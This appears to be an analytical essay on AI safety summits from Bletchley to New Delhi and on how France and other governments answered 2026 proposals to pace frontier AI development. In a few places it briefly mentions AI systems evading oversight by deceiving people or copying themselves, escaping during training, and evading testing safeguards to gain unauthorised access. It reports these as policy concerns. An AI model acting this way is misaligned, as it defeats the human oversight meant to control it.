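The strongest language is in the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories, including the United States and China, warned of catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", from the most capable models. They agreed to study the risks together and to write policies suited to each country, while keeping regulation "pro-innovation and proportionate". They did not propose to limit training. A statement to the UK Parliament lists other results, including a British AI Safety Institute and a scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

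Governments came closest to discussing a limit in Seoul. In texts reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers from 27 countries, including all six near-frontier states, planned to identify the point at which risks from frontier models "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". Their two examples were a model that helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* adds that they wanted proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit. Governments could later have attached a cap to a shared risk threshold, though the threshold itself would not have been one.

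Companies went further than governments did. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit and, in the most extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a voluntary limit on frontier AI that each company sets for itself.

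Five of the sixteen signatories came from near-frontier states: Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE. They gave up little by making the promise, because a follower normally reaches a dangerous capability after the leaders do. Still, none of the five rejected a conditional halt in principle.

The signatories of the Paris statement praised the two earlier summits and then wrote, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". eTrade for all, a UN-led trade and development partnership, explains that in diplomatic language "noting" something stops just short of ignoring it. The statement omits the risk thresholds planned in Seoul.

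*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counted references to safety in the leaders' declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The Paris count overstates that declaration's attention to safety, since one reference is the name of the Bletchley summit and two are the adjective "safe" in a list of virtues.

The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), refers to the security of AI systems and to "industry-led voluntary measures". A working group had proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared library of testing tools, which seems to have become the declaration's "Trusted AI Commons". The United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the declaration, so it probably requires very little of anyone.

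The six states' signatures do not divide them by distance from the frontier. All six warned of catastrophe in 2023 and endorsed a text without the word "safety" in 2026. Of the six, only France, Japan and South Korea signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, but its only signatories were the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. The next day, India and the two Gulf states signed the ministers' text, which was more specific about severe risks than the leaders' declaration.

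### The speeches and refusals in Paris

Emmanuel Macron's speech at the Grand Palais on 10 February was mostly about money and speed. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, in *AI Summit For Action Day 1*, report that he proposed a "Notre Dame strategy" for AI, meaning that France should pursue it as urgently as it had rebuilt the cathedral. He also promoted French nuclear power with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a reply to Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill".

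Macron described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that he chose these over the EU's usual themes of fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness. He also promised simpler European rules, saying "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025).

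The European rules in question mostly imposed duties such as reporting and testing, which France had already tried to weaken in 2023. The speech is therefore fairly good evidence of Macron's view of those duties, but not of his view of a cap.

US Vice-President JD Vance came closer to rejecting limits on development. Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption* quotes him as saying that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. He also suggested that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should check who the regulation would benefit.

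This is a version of the lock-in argument, the claim that limits protect whoever is ahead, applied to companies instead of countries. A government that is ahead can evidently make this argument too, since Vance was speaking for the leading state and said in the same speech that the United States intended to stay ahead.

The United States then declined to sign the statement. CSIS reports that American officials disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain also declined, for almost the opposite reason. A spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

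Pinsent Masons suspects that Britain's hopes for a good trade relationship with Trump also influenced its refusal to sign the summit statement, though the British government denied that its decision was about the United States. The statement contained no limit on frontier AI, so neither Britain nor the United States refused to sign because of one.

Saudi Arabia's absence is harder to interpret. It is not among the signatories in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) or on the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counts 61 countries, three more than the Canadian list, so Saudi Arabia may have signed late. It had already signed the stronger texts at Bletchley and Seoul.

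### The €109 billion

On the eve of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion ($112 billion) of investment in French AI, nearly all of it private or foreign. Stargardter of Reuters listed some of the pledges, and Bird & Bird's *Overview of the French market and French legal framework* gives a range for the Emirati pledge.

| Investor | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | A data centre of up to 1 gigawatt |
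| Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm | €20 billion | AI projects |
| Fluidstack, a cloud company | €10 billion for the first phase | A nuclear-powered supercomputer, operational by 2026 |
| Amazon | €6 billion by 2031 | Cloud infrastructure |
| Digital Realty | Up to €6 billion | Data centres in Marseille and around Paris |
| Apollo | $5 billion | Energy for AI |
| Equinix | €630 million | Data centres around Paris and in Bordeaux |
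| Mistral | No amount given | Europe's largest supercomputer |

These pledges add up to €77 billion to €97 billion, depending mainly on how much the UAE spends. Smaller investors presumably account for the rest. Amazon had already pledged €1.2 billion of its total at an investment event in May 2024.

The UAE's share is between 28% and 46% of the €109 billion, so another near-frontier state was the largest backer of France's sovereign AI ambitions. Its money will help build a campus in France, but the companies training models there will not necessarily be French.

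Most of the €109 billion was for data centres, and the government had identified 35 sites for them. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the whole sum would buy about 3 gigawatts of capacity. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, thought France needed at least 5 to 6 gigawatts by 2028 to have a tenth of American AI capacity. France also planned to train 100,000 AI specialists a year, up from 40,000.

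It is unclear how much of this money had turned into working data centres by late 2026. The available signs suggest that most of the large sites were still being planned or built:

- On 30 January 2026 the AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, gathered the developers of the summit's projects and the grid operator in Paris, according to the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026).
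- In May a working group launched by the government still described turning the €109 billion into reality as a goal, in its *Rapport Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages* (2026).
- In June, Boursorama's *En France, l'arrivée d'énormes centres de données bouscule les territoires* (2026) described the spread of giant data centres across the country in the future tense.

Mistral's 13,800 chips for its site south of Paris are a sign of progress, but only a small fraction of what the summit promised.

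France has meanwhile attracted a second round of pledges. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) reports that an investment summit drew more than €110 billion for about 10 gigawatts of capacity, including €75 billion for three sites in the north. This is about €11 billion ($12.7 billion) per gigawatt, roughly a third of Epoch AI's estimate, so the total probably excludes the cost of most of the chips. Officials and investors warned that grid connections and permits could delay construction. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reports several more data-centre announcements in November.

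Critics doubt that the French will benefit most from the investment. A question published by the Assemblée nationale asks what a planned site would bring to the economy when most of its components come from abroad. Observatoire des multinationales' *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026) argues that American technology companies and the financial sector have the most to gain.

The pledges gave Macron a motive to avoid talking about limits, and it had little to do with France's rank in AI. He was courting investors, who will build data centres only if they expect demand for AI to grow. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh have the same motive, although neither has a model as good as Mistral's.

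### Other causes of the turn

France had dropped "safety" from the summit's name by May 2024, when the leaders in Seoul said in their declaration that they looked forward to an "AI Action Summit". Joe Biden was still the American president, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did not release its cheap reasoning model R1 until January 2025. Neither Trump's return nor DeepSeek can explain the change of name, though both could have affected the speeches and the investment amounts.

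The new administration in Washington made a safety agreement less likely. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety within days of taking office, and pushing for stricter rules at the summit would have risked an American boycott. Attitudes to regulation were changing in Brussels too. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had criticised the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models in September 2024, and the European Commission had promised to act on his report.

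Two events in January 2025 added some urgency to Europe's plans. OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate project in the United States, and Pinsent Masons suggests that the French and European packages were a response to it. DeepSeek then showed that a developer outside the United States could offer strong AI for much less money. RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025) presents both as background to the European plans.

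DeepSeek's success could also have strengthened fears of lock-in, since a cap deprives a follower of more if it could otherwise catch up cheaply. But a government that had just learned how cheaply it could catch up would want to invest more even if nobody had mentioned a cap.

French politics and industrial policy probably best explain the change of title. Macron had hosted annual investment summits since 2018, so he was applying a familiar format to AI, a fashionable technology. His coalition had lost its absolute majority in parliament in 2022 and more seats in 2024, and he could not run for president again in 2027. Foreign investment was one of the few successes he could still announce without parliament. This electoral motive is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

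Some governments may also have tired of the safety agenda. eTrade for all calls the agenda's long-term risks speculative and prefers to discuss jobs and the public good. But the researchers and campaigners who worked on those risks were still interested, since many of the roughly 100 events around the summit were about frontier AI and loss of control.

### A likelihood calculation

An event that several causes could have produced is weak evidence for any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that before considering Paris, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that fear of lock-in pushes near-frontier hosts away from safety. Suppose also that this fear, if it exists, has a 60% chance of turning a summit towards investment on its own.

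Four other causes were present in Paris in any case. The observer gives the new American administration a 40% chance of producing the same turn on its own, French political and industrial aims 50%, DeepSeek 20%, and fatigue with safety 20%. If the causes act independently, the summit stays focused on safety only if every one of them fails. The chance of a turn to investment is therefore

without lock-in: 1 − (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.81

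with lock-in: 1 − (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.92.

The summit's turn to investment is only about 1.14 times as likely if the fear of lock-in is real as if it is not. Multiplying the observer's initial odds of 3 to 7 (0.43) by 1.14 gives 0.49, which raises the estimated probability that the fear is real from 30% to about 33%.

If chance were the only other possible cause of the summit's turn to investment, with a probability of 10%, the turn would be 6.4 times as likely with lock-in as without it, and the estimate would rise from 30% to 73%. But Paris is strong evidence only if the other causes are very weak. Even if the observer halves all four of their probabilities, the estimate rises only to 40%.

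The causes were not really independent, since Trump's return probably made French officials more confident about their industrial plans. The calculation also treats the turn as a single event, although the title, the statement and the investment package could have had different causes. Whatever numbers are used, the main difficulty is that no government proposed a cap in Paris, so France had none to reject. The accounts by CSIS, DFRLab and RAND also do not mention France turning down a draft risk threshold.

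### What Seoul and New Delhi add

South Korea was also a near-frontier state when it hosted the second summit, and it kept safety central. It ranked just behind France on the Global AI Index, and two large Korean companies with their own models signed the commitments. The contrast with Paris is evidence against the idea that closeness to the frontier makes a host avoid safety.

In the calculation, a summit that keeps its focus on safety is stronger evidence than one that loses it. Seoul could have stayed focused on safety under lock-in only if the fear of lock-in had failed to turn the summit away from safety, which had a probability of 40%. Seoul's continued focus on safety would therefore multiply the odds by 0.4 and cut the estimate from 33% to 16%, regardless of any other causes.

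That is too harsh, because South Korea did not control the agenda alone. Britain had started the summit series and co-hosted this one, and the topic was still popular in Washington. If a fearful South Korea had only a 20% chance of changing the agenda against British wishes, the estimate would fall to 28%. Leaders at the Seoul summit also gave innovation and inclusivity the same status as safety, which began the broadening that Paris completed.

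India, another near-frontier host, also emphasised development at its New Delhi summit. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that policymakers saw the summit as a natural continuation of Paris and that it often felt like a trade fair. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology within two years.

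That timetable looks optimistic. The conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and its rival Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. If both spend at an even pace, together they will invest only about $50 billion in the first two years.

The New Delhi summit should count for less than the Paris summit. India co-chaired the Paris summit, so the two are not independent observations. A country with hundreds of millions of poor people would also have stressed health, farming and education however far it was from the frontier. If the two summits counted equally, India's emphasis on development would bring the estimate back to about 31%.

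The Indian debate did include a concern close to lock-in. Nidhi Singh, a researcher at Carnegie India, writes in the compendium that governance should not "entrench the existing concentration of technological capability". This matches the argument better than anything in Macron's speech, but it is not a government statement. Singh is also writing about governance in general, whereas a loose cap that stopped the leaders first could reduce concentration.

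Once again the firmest opposition to global rules came from the United States. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI and invited other countries to build their own capability on American technology. Arthur Mensch of Mistral was concerned with access to AI rather than limits on it. He warned that a foreign supplier could switch off a system a hospital or government depends on, and the American order of June 2026 later gave his warning more force.

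### The dispute over what Paris meant

Defenders of the Paris summit say the earlier agenda was too narrow. Bletchley brought together about 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Many of those countries will never build a frontier model but will feel the effects of such models on jobs, prices and elections. eTrade for all therefore calls the summit a success and praises its attention to market concentration and energy use.

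Paris did produce some work on these subjects. Governments agreed to set up a network of observatories to study how AI changes jobs, and the International Energy Agency announced one for AI's electricity use. Donors pledged €400 million to Current AI, a new non-profit fund for public-interest projects that hopes to reach €2.5 billion in five years. Singh and colleagues make a similar case about New Delhi, where India wanted to discuss how people use AI instead of who builds the best model. A government can prefer that focus without opposing a limit on training.

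Critics mainly complained that the summit dropped work governments had already agreed to do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS notes that frontier models had become much more capable since Bletchley, so governments were paying less attention as the risks grew.

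The companies mostly did what they had promised in Seoul. Many had published their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, though none presented one there and they showed new products instead. Governments have a weaker record. Their ministers had planned to propose risk thresholds before Paris, but the summit statement contains none.

"Abandoned commitments" is still slightly too strong, because the ministers in Seoul had stated only a plan and an "ambition". France was also one of 27 countries responsible for the work, along with the United States, Britain and the other five near-frontier states. As host, it had the best chance to put the thresholds on the agenda and deserves more of the blame than most. India had the same chance a year later and did not take it. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that delegates in the corridors in New Delhi discussed loss of control more urgently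 than ever, but that the subject did not make it into the official outcome. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027.

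## How governments answered the 2026 calls to slow frontier development

In 2026, employees of American laboratories, and then a chief executive of one, asked governments to slow frontier development, which none of the four summits had done. The lock-in argument can now be tested against an actual slowdown proposal.

### The staff letter and Amodei's two essays

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The tools alone would not delay any model.

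Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in a September essay, urging companies to improve their models more slowly, according to *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). He asked for an antitrust waiver so that the leading developers could work out safety measures together, and proposed "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors who would work permanently inside each company. All of this was voluntary because Amodei thought legislation would take too long to rely on alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed that development needed pacing.

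In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the idea into proposed legislation for frontier laboratories. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and the government could block a risky training run. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so the plan would pace development rather than cap it. *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026) presented the plan to French readers as an update of Amodei's doctrine.

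Both essays were aimed at companies and Washington, and no other government received a text to sign or refuse. Amodei addressed other governments at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, but he asked them for less. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states assess frontier models. Altman came closer to proposing a limit when he told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe.

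Foreign and finance ministers were therefore commenting on somebody else's proposal. Their comments are weaker evidence than a vote would be, but they are the best available so far.

### Whether the terms would bind a company of Mistral's size

The September terms would bind Mistral only if it volunteered. Whether the November plan would bind it depends on who counts as a frontier laboratory. Mistral probably used about 10^25 FLOP to train Large 4, so a law with California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude it. A threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has recommended for large developers since June, might just include it.

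An American law would also need a way to bind a French company. Sales in the United States could provide one, and Mistral evidently wants American customers, since it advertised in New York's Grand Central station in May.

Mistral also plans to expand quickly, to 200 megawatts of computing power by the end of 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030, according to Reuters' *Mistral rejects Pope Leo criticism of AI military use* (2026). At about 2 kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts would run 100,000 chips. Under the assumptions used for Large 4, they could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in two months. Mistral intends to rent some of this capacity to other laboratories, but it would need only a fifth of it to pass 10^26, so terms that don't cover the company today could apply to it by 2028.

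The waiting period matters more to a follower than the paperwork does, and it could help or hurt. Suppose a leader produces a much stronger model every 180 days, and a follower improving at the same speed is 180 days behind. Mistral is probably a little further behind than that. If a 75-day wait applied only to the leader and stopped its progress completely, the leader would take 255 days to make 180 days' worth of progress. The follower would gain 75 days in each cycle and catch up after 2.4 cycles, or about 1.7 years.

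In practice, the leader's engineers would keep working with older models during the wait. If they progressed at half speed, the follower would gain 37.5 days in each 217.5-day cycle and would need 2.9 years to catch up.

The result reverses if the follower also has to wait. It would still be 180 days' worth of progress behind, but that much progress would now take either developer 255 days.

| Who waits | Leader's progress during the wait | Follower's lag |
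|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Full speed | Stays at 180 days |
| Leader only | None | Gone after about 1.7 years |
| Leader only | Half speed | Gone after about 2.9 years |
| Both | None | Grows to 255 days |

The plan's effect on Mistral depends largely on what "much stronger" is measured against. If the benchmark is the best model in the world, Mistral would have to wait only once it was in the lead. If it is the developer's own previous model, Mistral would have to wait after every big improvement and would fall further behind in calendar time. Amodei wrote the plan for frontier laboratories, which suggests the first reading, but a French minister would want the plan to state this explicitly.

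Ten embedded evaluators at $500,000 a year each, an invented but generous figure, would cost $5 million, less than 0.2% of what Mistral raised in September. Mistral might reasonably worry more about letting outsiders see its unreleased work.

### The French response, September to December

The finance minister, Roland Lescure, gave Reuters the bluntest answer on 18 September. He described the American proposal as "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place" and said he could clearly see the self-interest in it. This is the lock-in argument, and no other ministerial statement supports it as well. Lescure's country probably has the most capable model of the six, unless South Korea does.

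Mistral made much the same complaint in the same article, accusing some incumbents of using the moment to "consolidate their market position" through regulation that favoured them. It also noted that the risks had been clear for months. The complaint reflects more than Mistral's own interests, because a senior minister agreed with it and the state has an indirect stake in the company.

Lescure did not say which kind of slowdown he meant. If the terms bound only the leaders, "everyone behind them" could keep going, and France had reason to welcome that. He may have assumed that any rule written in San Francisco would eventually apply to Mistral. He may also not have looked closely at the terms, since he was answering a reporter rather than negotiating.

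On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which had more than 20 signatories. France did not sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called France's absence particularly visible and reported that the AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented on it. It also warned against treating a missing signature as opposition.

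The next day, Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and language models. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". He said that a race to develop frontier models was already under way and that France intended to take part.

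On 23 September the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Security Council meeting that France had convened. According to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), he said that AI capabilities must develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Taken literally, this would mean pacing development, and it resembles the common limit that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested. Barrot offered no mechanism, but he made the statement five days after his colleague had dismissed a slowdown as a way for the leaders to stay ahead.

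On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* quotes him as saying that AI "poses real risks to our collective security". He wanted independent public assessments of the most advanced models, faster alerts after serious incidents and accountability for developers.

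The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Finnish-Norwegian call by name, among other earlier initiatives. France therefore probably had no deep objection to that call in September. It had arranged its own UN meeting for the same week and may have preferred to sign a text it had written.

A few days later, Macron said in a video address that AI should be checked the way toys are, and warned that people could lose control of it. The Ukrainian magazine Focus reports the remarks in Бережная (2026), *ИИ нужно проверять, как игрушки*. In the same address, he named France and Canada as countries that could compete with the Americans and the Chinese.

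By December Macron was again urging Europe to move faster on AI. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports his appeal for more public and private money. On 2 December, 23 days after the safety declaration, the government published a second Paris call, this time for European technological leadership and competitiveness (Élysée, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders*, 2026). EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research in sovereign AI, launched the same day.

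Macron still called for AI safety measures. Kommersant's *Макрон: страны ЕС не успевают адаптироваться к развитию ИИ* (2026) summarises his interview with Politico, in which he said Europe needed its own frontier model and called it unacceptable to rely on American models alone or on American and Chinese ones. He also proposed an international mechanism with requirements for developers and independent tests before release. He said governments should lead regulation and Europe should discuss common safety standards with the United States and China. His proposal overlaps with Amodei's November plan in its call for testing, but it has no waiting period.

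### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

The Paris Call includes no commitment to slow frontier development. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Under the Call, governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyber and biological misuse and to loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share testing tools. Governments will also provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

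In the declaration, developers promise to disclose what their models can do and where they fail, and to install mechanisms for shutting them down, "including during training and internal use". Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all signed it. Mistral did so about seven weeks after accusing its rivals of seeking favourable regulation. It has agreed to be able to pause its own training, but the declaration sets no criteria for when it should.

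The main criticism of the Paris Call is that it lacks a means of enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this argument to the French AI safety group CeSIA. The signatories also set no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

### Whether France can favour tests and oppose a slowdown

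A government can want every powerful model tested and still want more of them built, as with cars or medicines. Tests apply to leaders and followers alike and need not change who is ahead. In the earlier inequality, they leave p and q about equal and add a little to K. A government that feared lock-in and one that was only moderately worried about AI would both prefer tests to a slowdown, so France's preference for tests does not show which motive it has.

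How much the two positions differ depends on what happens when a model fails a test. The test only produces information if the developer may release the model anyway, but if the developer must fix it first, the test delays the release and Macron has accepted a mild form of pacing. The independent pre-release tests he wants would be stricter than the rules for most toys, which European manufacturers can usually assess themselves against common standards.

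The toy comparison works for misuse, because a model that helps criminals break into a hospital does most of its damage after release, and a test just before release comes early enough. The comparison works less well for loss of control, which Macron mentioned in the same speech, because a model, unlike a toy, could escape during training, before the test takes place. The Finnish-Norwegian signatories were worried about AI systems that had already evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

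The shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call deal with that period, as would Amodei's waiting period. If Macron means what he says about human control, he has a reason to want some check between one model and the next. He could ask for one that exempts followers, but so far he has not, most likely because he thinks any talk of slowing down is bad for investment in France.

### The other five states

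The two declarations of autumn 2026 are the closest most of the other states have come to an official position. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is slightly more ambitious than the Paris Call. It asks for mandatory testing before deployment and suggests exploring an international institution that could verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a meeting could lead to a limit, but the signatories did not propose one.

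| State | Finnish-Norwegian call, at launch | Paris Call | Official statement on slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Absent | Signed | Lescure hostile, Barrot close to pacing in principle |
| South Korea | Absent | Absent | None known |
| Japan | Absent | Signed | None known |
| India | Absent | Absent | None known |
| UAE | Signed | Absent | None known |
| Saudi Arabia | Absent | Absent | None known |

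The UAE's signature is the most surprising. Abdullah bin Zayed, the foreign minister and deputy prime minister, signed the September call although the United States had not. A day later Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Xinhua reports. If dependence on American chips had decided the UAE's position, it would probably not have signed. But the call is not binding, and the UAE may have judged that the United States would not object. As a host of OpenAI's chips, the UAE could also benefit from an institution that certifies trustworthy sites.

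The evidence that Japan signed the Paris Call comes from the Dutch government's list of nine countries, which also includes Britain and Sierra Leone. Stanciuc counted six countries on 10 November, omitting Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, but included the Japanese developer Sakana AI among the companies. The Dutch list is probably more reliable because a signatory published it. The Paris Call required no change in Japanese policy, since its text builds on Japan's Hiroshima Process.

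India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia signed neither text, and none appears to have taken a public position on the slowdown by early December. The simplest explanation is that nobody required them to. The UN had scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July in Geneva, before the staff letter came out. Of the six states, only France had a seat on the Security Council in September. The Finnish-Norwegian call was open to later signatures, and it is unclear which governments Macron invited to join his.

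South Korea's silence would be the most useful to understand, because its best model may be ahead of Mistral's and its frontier project has just begun. A state can build its own capacity and still be willing to discuss limits, as South Korea was when it hosted the Seoul summit, so the money the government wants to spend on the project does not necessarily mean it opposes them.

Companies in these five states also said less than the European ones. If Stanciuc's list is right, Sakana AI supported the Paris Call, which is a commitment to testing and shutdown mechanisms. That support is not evidence of how fast Japan wants frontier models to improve.

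### Germany and the EU

Germany took nearly the same position as France. Its digital ministry told Reuters that stopping AI development was unrealistic because Europe needed digital sovereignty. Amodei had proposed only slowing development, so the ministry was rejecting a stronger measure than the one he proposed. Three days later Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for mandatory testing.

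Germany has no general-purpose developer as strong as Mistral. If being close to the frontier made governments hostile to a slowdown, German officials should have objected less than French ones, and the German ministry's tone was milder than Lescure's. Daniel Abbou, head of the German AI industry association, called the debate "irrelevant" for European companies, which he said first had to catch up. We would expect companies far behind to take that view if the terms bind only the leaders.

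Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more welcoming. On 16 September she said that the EU's rules put it in a position to shape global efforts against the risks, and five days later she signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. The EU already had binding evaluation duties for the largest models, so she gave up little by signing. Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions to her ideas. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed out that few leading developers are in Europe, although those developers want to sell there.

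The 27 EU leaders put catching up in AI first when they met in Dublin on 13 November. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had written in his invitation that AI now needed a dedicated discussion at their level. Stanciuc describes an agenda of funding, red tape and guardrails, with competitiveness as the top priority. Two outsiders were to brief the leaders: Arthur Mensch of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned for years that people could lose control of AI. The leaders then spent part of the day on the war in Ukraine. The published agenda did not include a slowdown, and with the gigafactories still stalled, most leaders probably saw no need to slow Europe's AI development further.

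### Britain, Canada and two states far behind

Britain and Canada are useful comparisons because both have serious AI industries but neither is among the six. The British foreign secretary told the Security Council that countries would get the full benefits of AI only with regulation in place, and asked for more transparency from companies. A week earlier, King Charles had hosted technology leaders in Scotland to discuss the dangers of AI. Britain was not among the first signatories of the September call but signed the Paris Call, according to the Dutch list.

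Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, signed both, and his office published the second as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) on the day it was agreed. Canada's main developer, Cohere, also signed. According to Macron, Canada is the country most like France in this race. If having a national champion made a government hostile to limits, Canada's government should have taken a position like Lescure's, but there is no sign that it did.

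Kenya's president, William Ruto, signed the September call, and Sierra Leone is on the Dutch list for the Paris Call. Neither country is likely to train a frontier model soon, and under the lock-in argument such states should accept limits easily. But Canada and Germany signed too, so the signatures do not show that Kenya and Sierra Leone signed because they are far from the frontier. Countries without their own models also had a particular reason to like the September text, because its signatories promised to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

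The US government opposed slowing down more openly than any other, even though several of its own companies had asked for a slowdown. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to press pause, and Trump promised to encourage AI and "not rein it in". Fear of being locked into second place cannot explain this position, because the United States already leads. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for equal emphasis on development and security, which commits Beijing to very little.

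### The charge of regulatory capture

Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called Amodei's September proposals regulatory capture, which means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to serve its own interests. He objected that a handful of large companies would decide what counts as dangerous, choose the inspectors and ask for an exemption from competition law. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, also described the November plan as regulatory capture, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

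Several European companies made cruder versions of the charge. Raphael Auphan, the chief operating officer of the Swiss software company Proton, called the proposals "totally self-serving" and thought the Americans wanted to keep their customers dependent. Ben Brooks of the German start-up Black Forest Labs worried more specifically that rules with arbitrary thresholds would discourage open innovation near the frontier. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, wanted to accelerate but liked the idea of embedded evaluators. Unlike Lescure and Mistral, he judged the parts of the proposal separately.

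Mistral and Hugging Face also have commercial interests in this dispute. Mistral gains if customers believe its rivals' warnings are marketing, and Hugging Face's business depends on a steady supply of new open models. Since every side has something to gain, self-interest alone is not enough reason to dismiss an argument.

A self-interested proposal can still reduce risk. In the 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, but the limits still worked. Likewise, Amodei's motives do not affect r, the amount by which a slowdown would cut the chance of a catastrophe.

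His motives do help predict the terms. A developer that wanted to protect its lead would choose rules that burdened its rivals heavily with little effect on itself, whether or not they made anyone safer. Governments therefore have good reason to check the details before accepting the general proposal, and they can check Kersting's objections one at a time.

The November plan addresses part of his argument. The government could block a training run, so the companies would no longer have the final say on what is dangerous. They might still be able to pick the inspectors, depending on how a legislature wrote the law. The antitrust exemption is the most serious remaining problem. If the leading laboratories are allowed to coordinate when they release models, they could also make agreements unrelated to safety, and a European rival excluded from the talks would be the last to learn of them.

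If the waiting period applies only to developers at the frontier, it doesn't fit the charge well, because Anthropic would be among the first to wait and a company six months behind would be among the first to benefit. France could test this by asking for an exemption for any developer whose best model is well behind the world's best. If the American laboratories refused, Lescure's suspicion would look justified. If they agreed and France still rejected the waiting period, the fear of staying in second place would not be its real reason.
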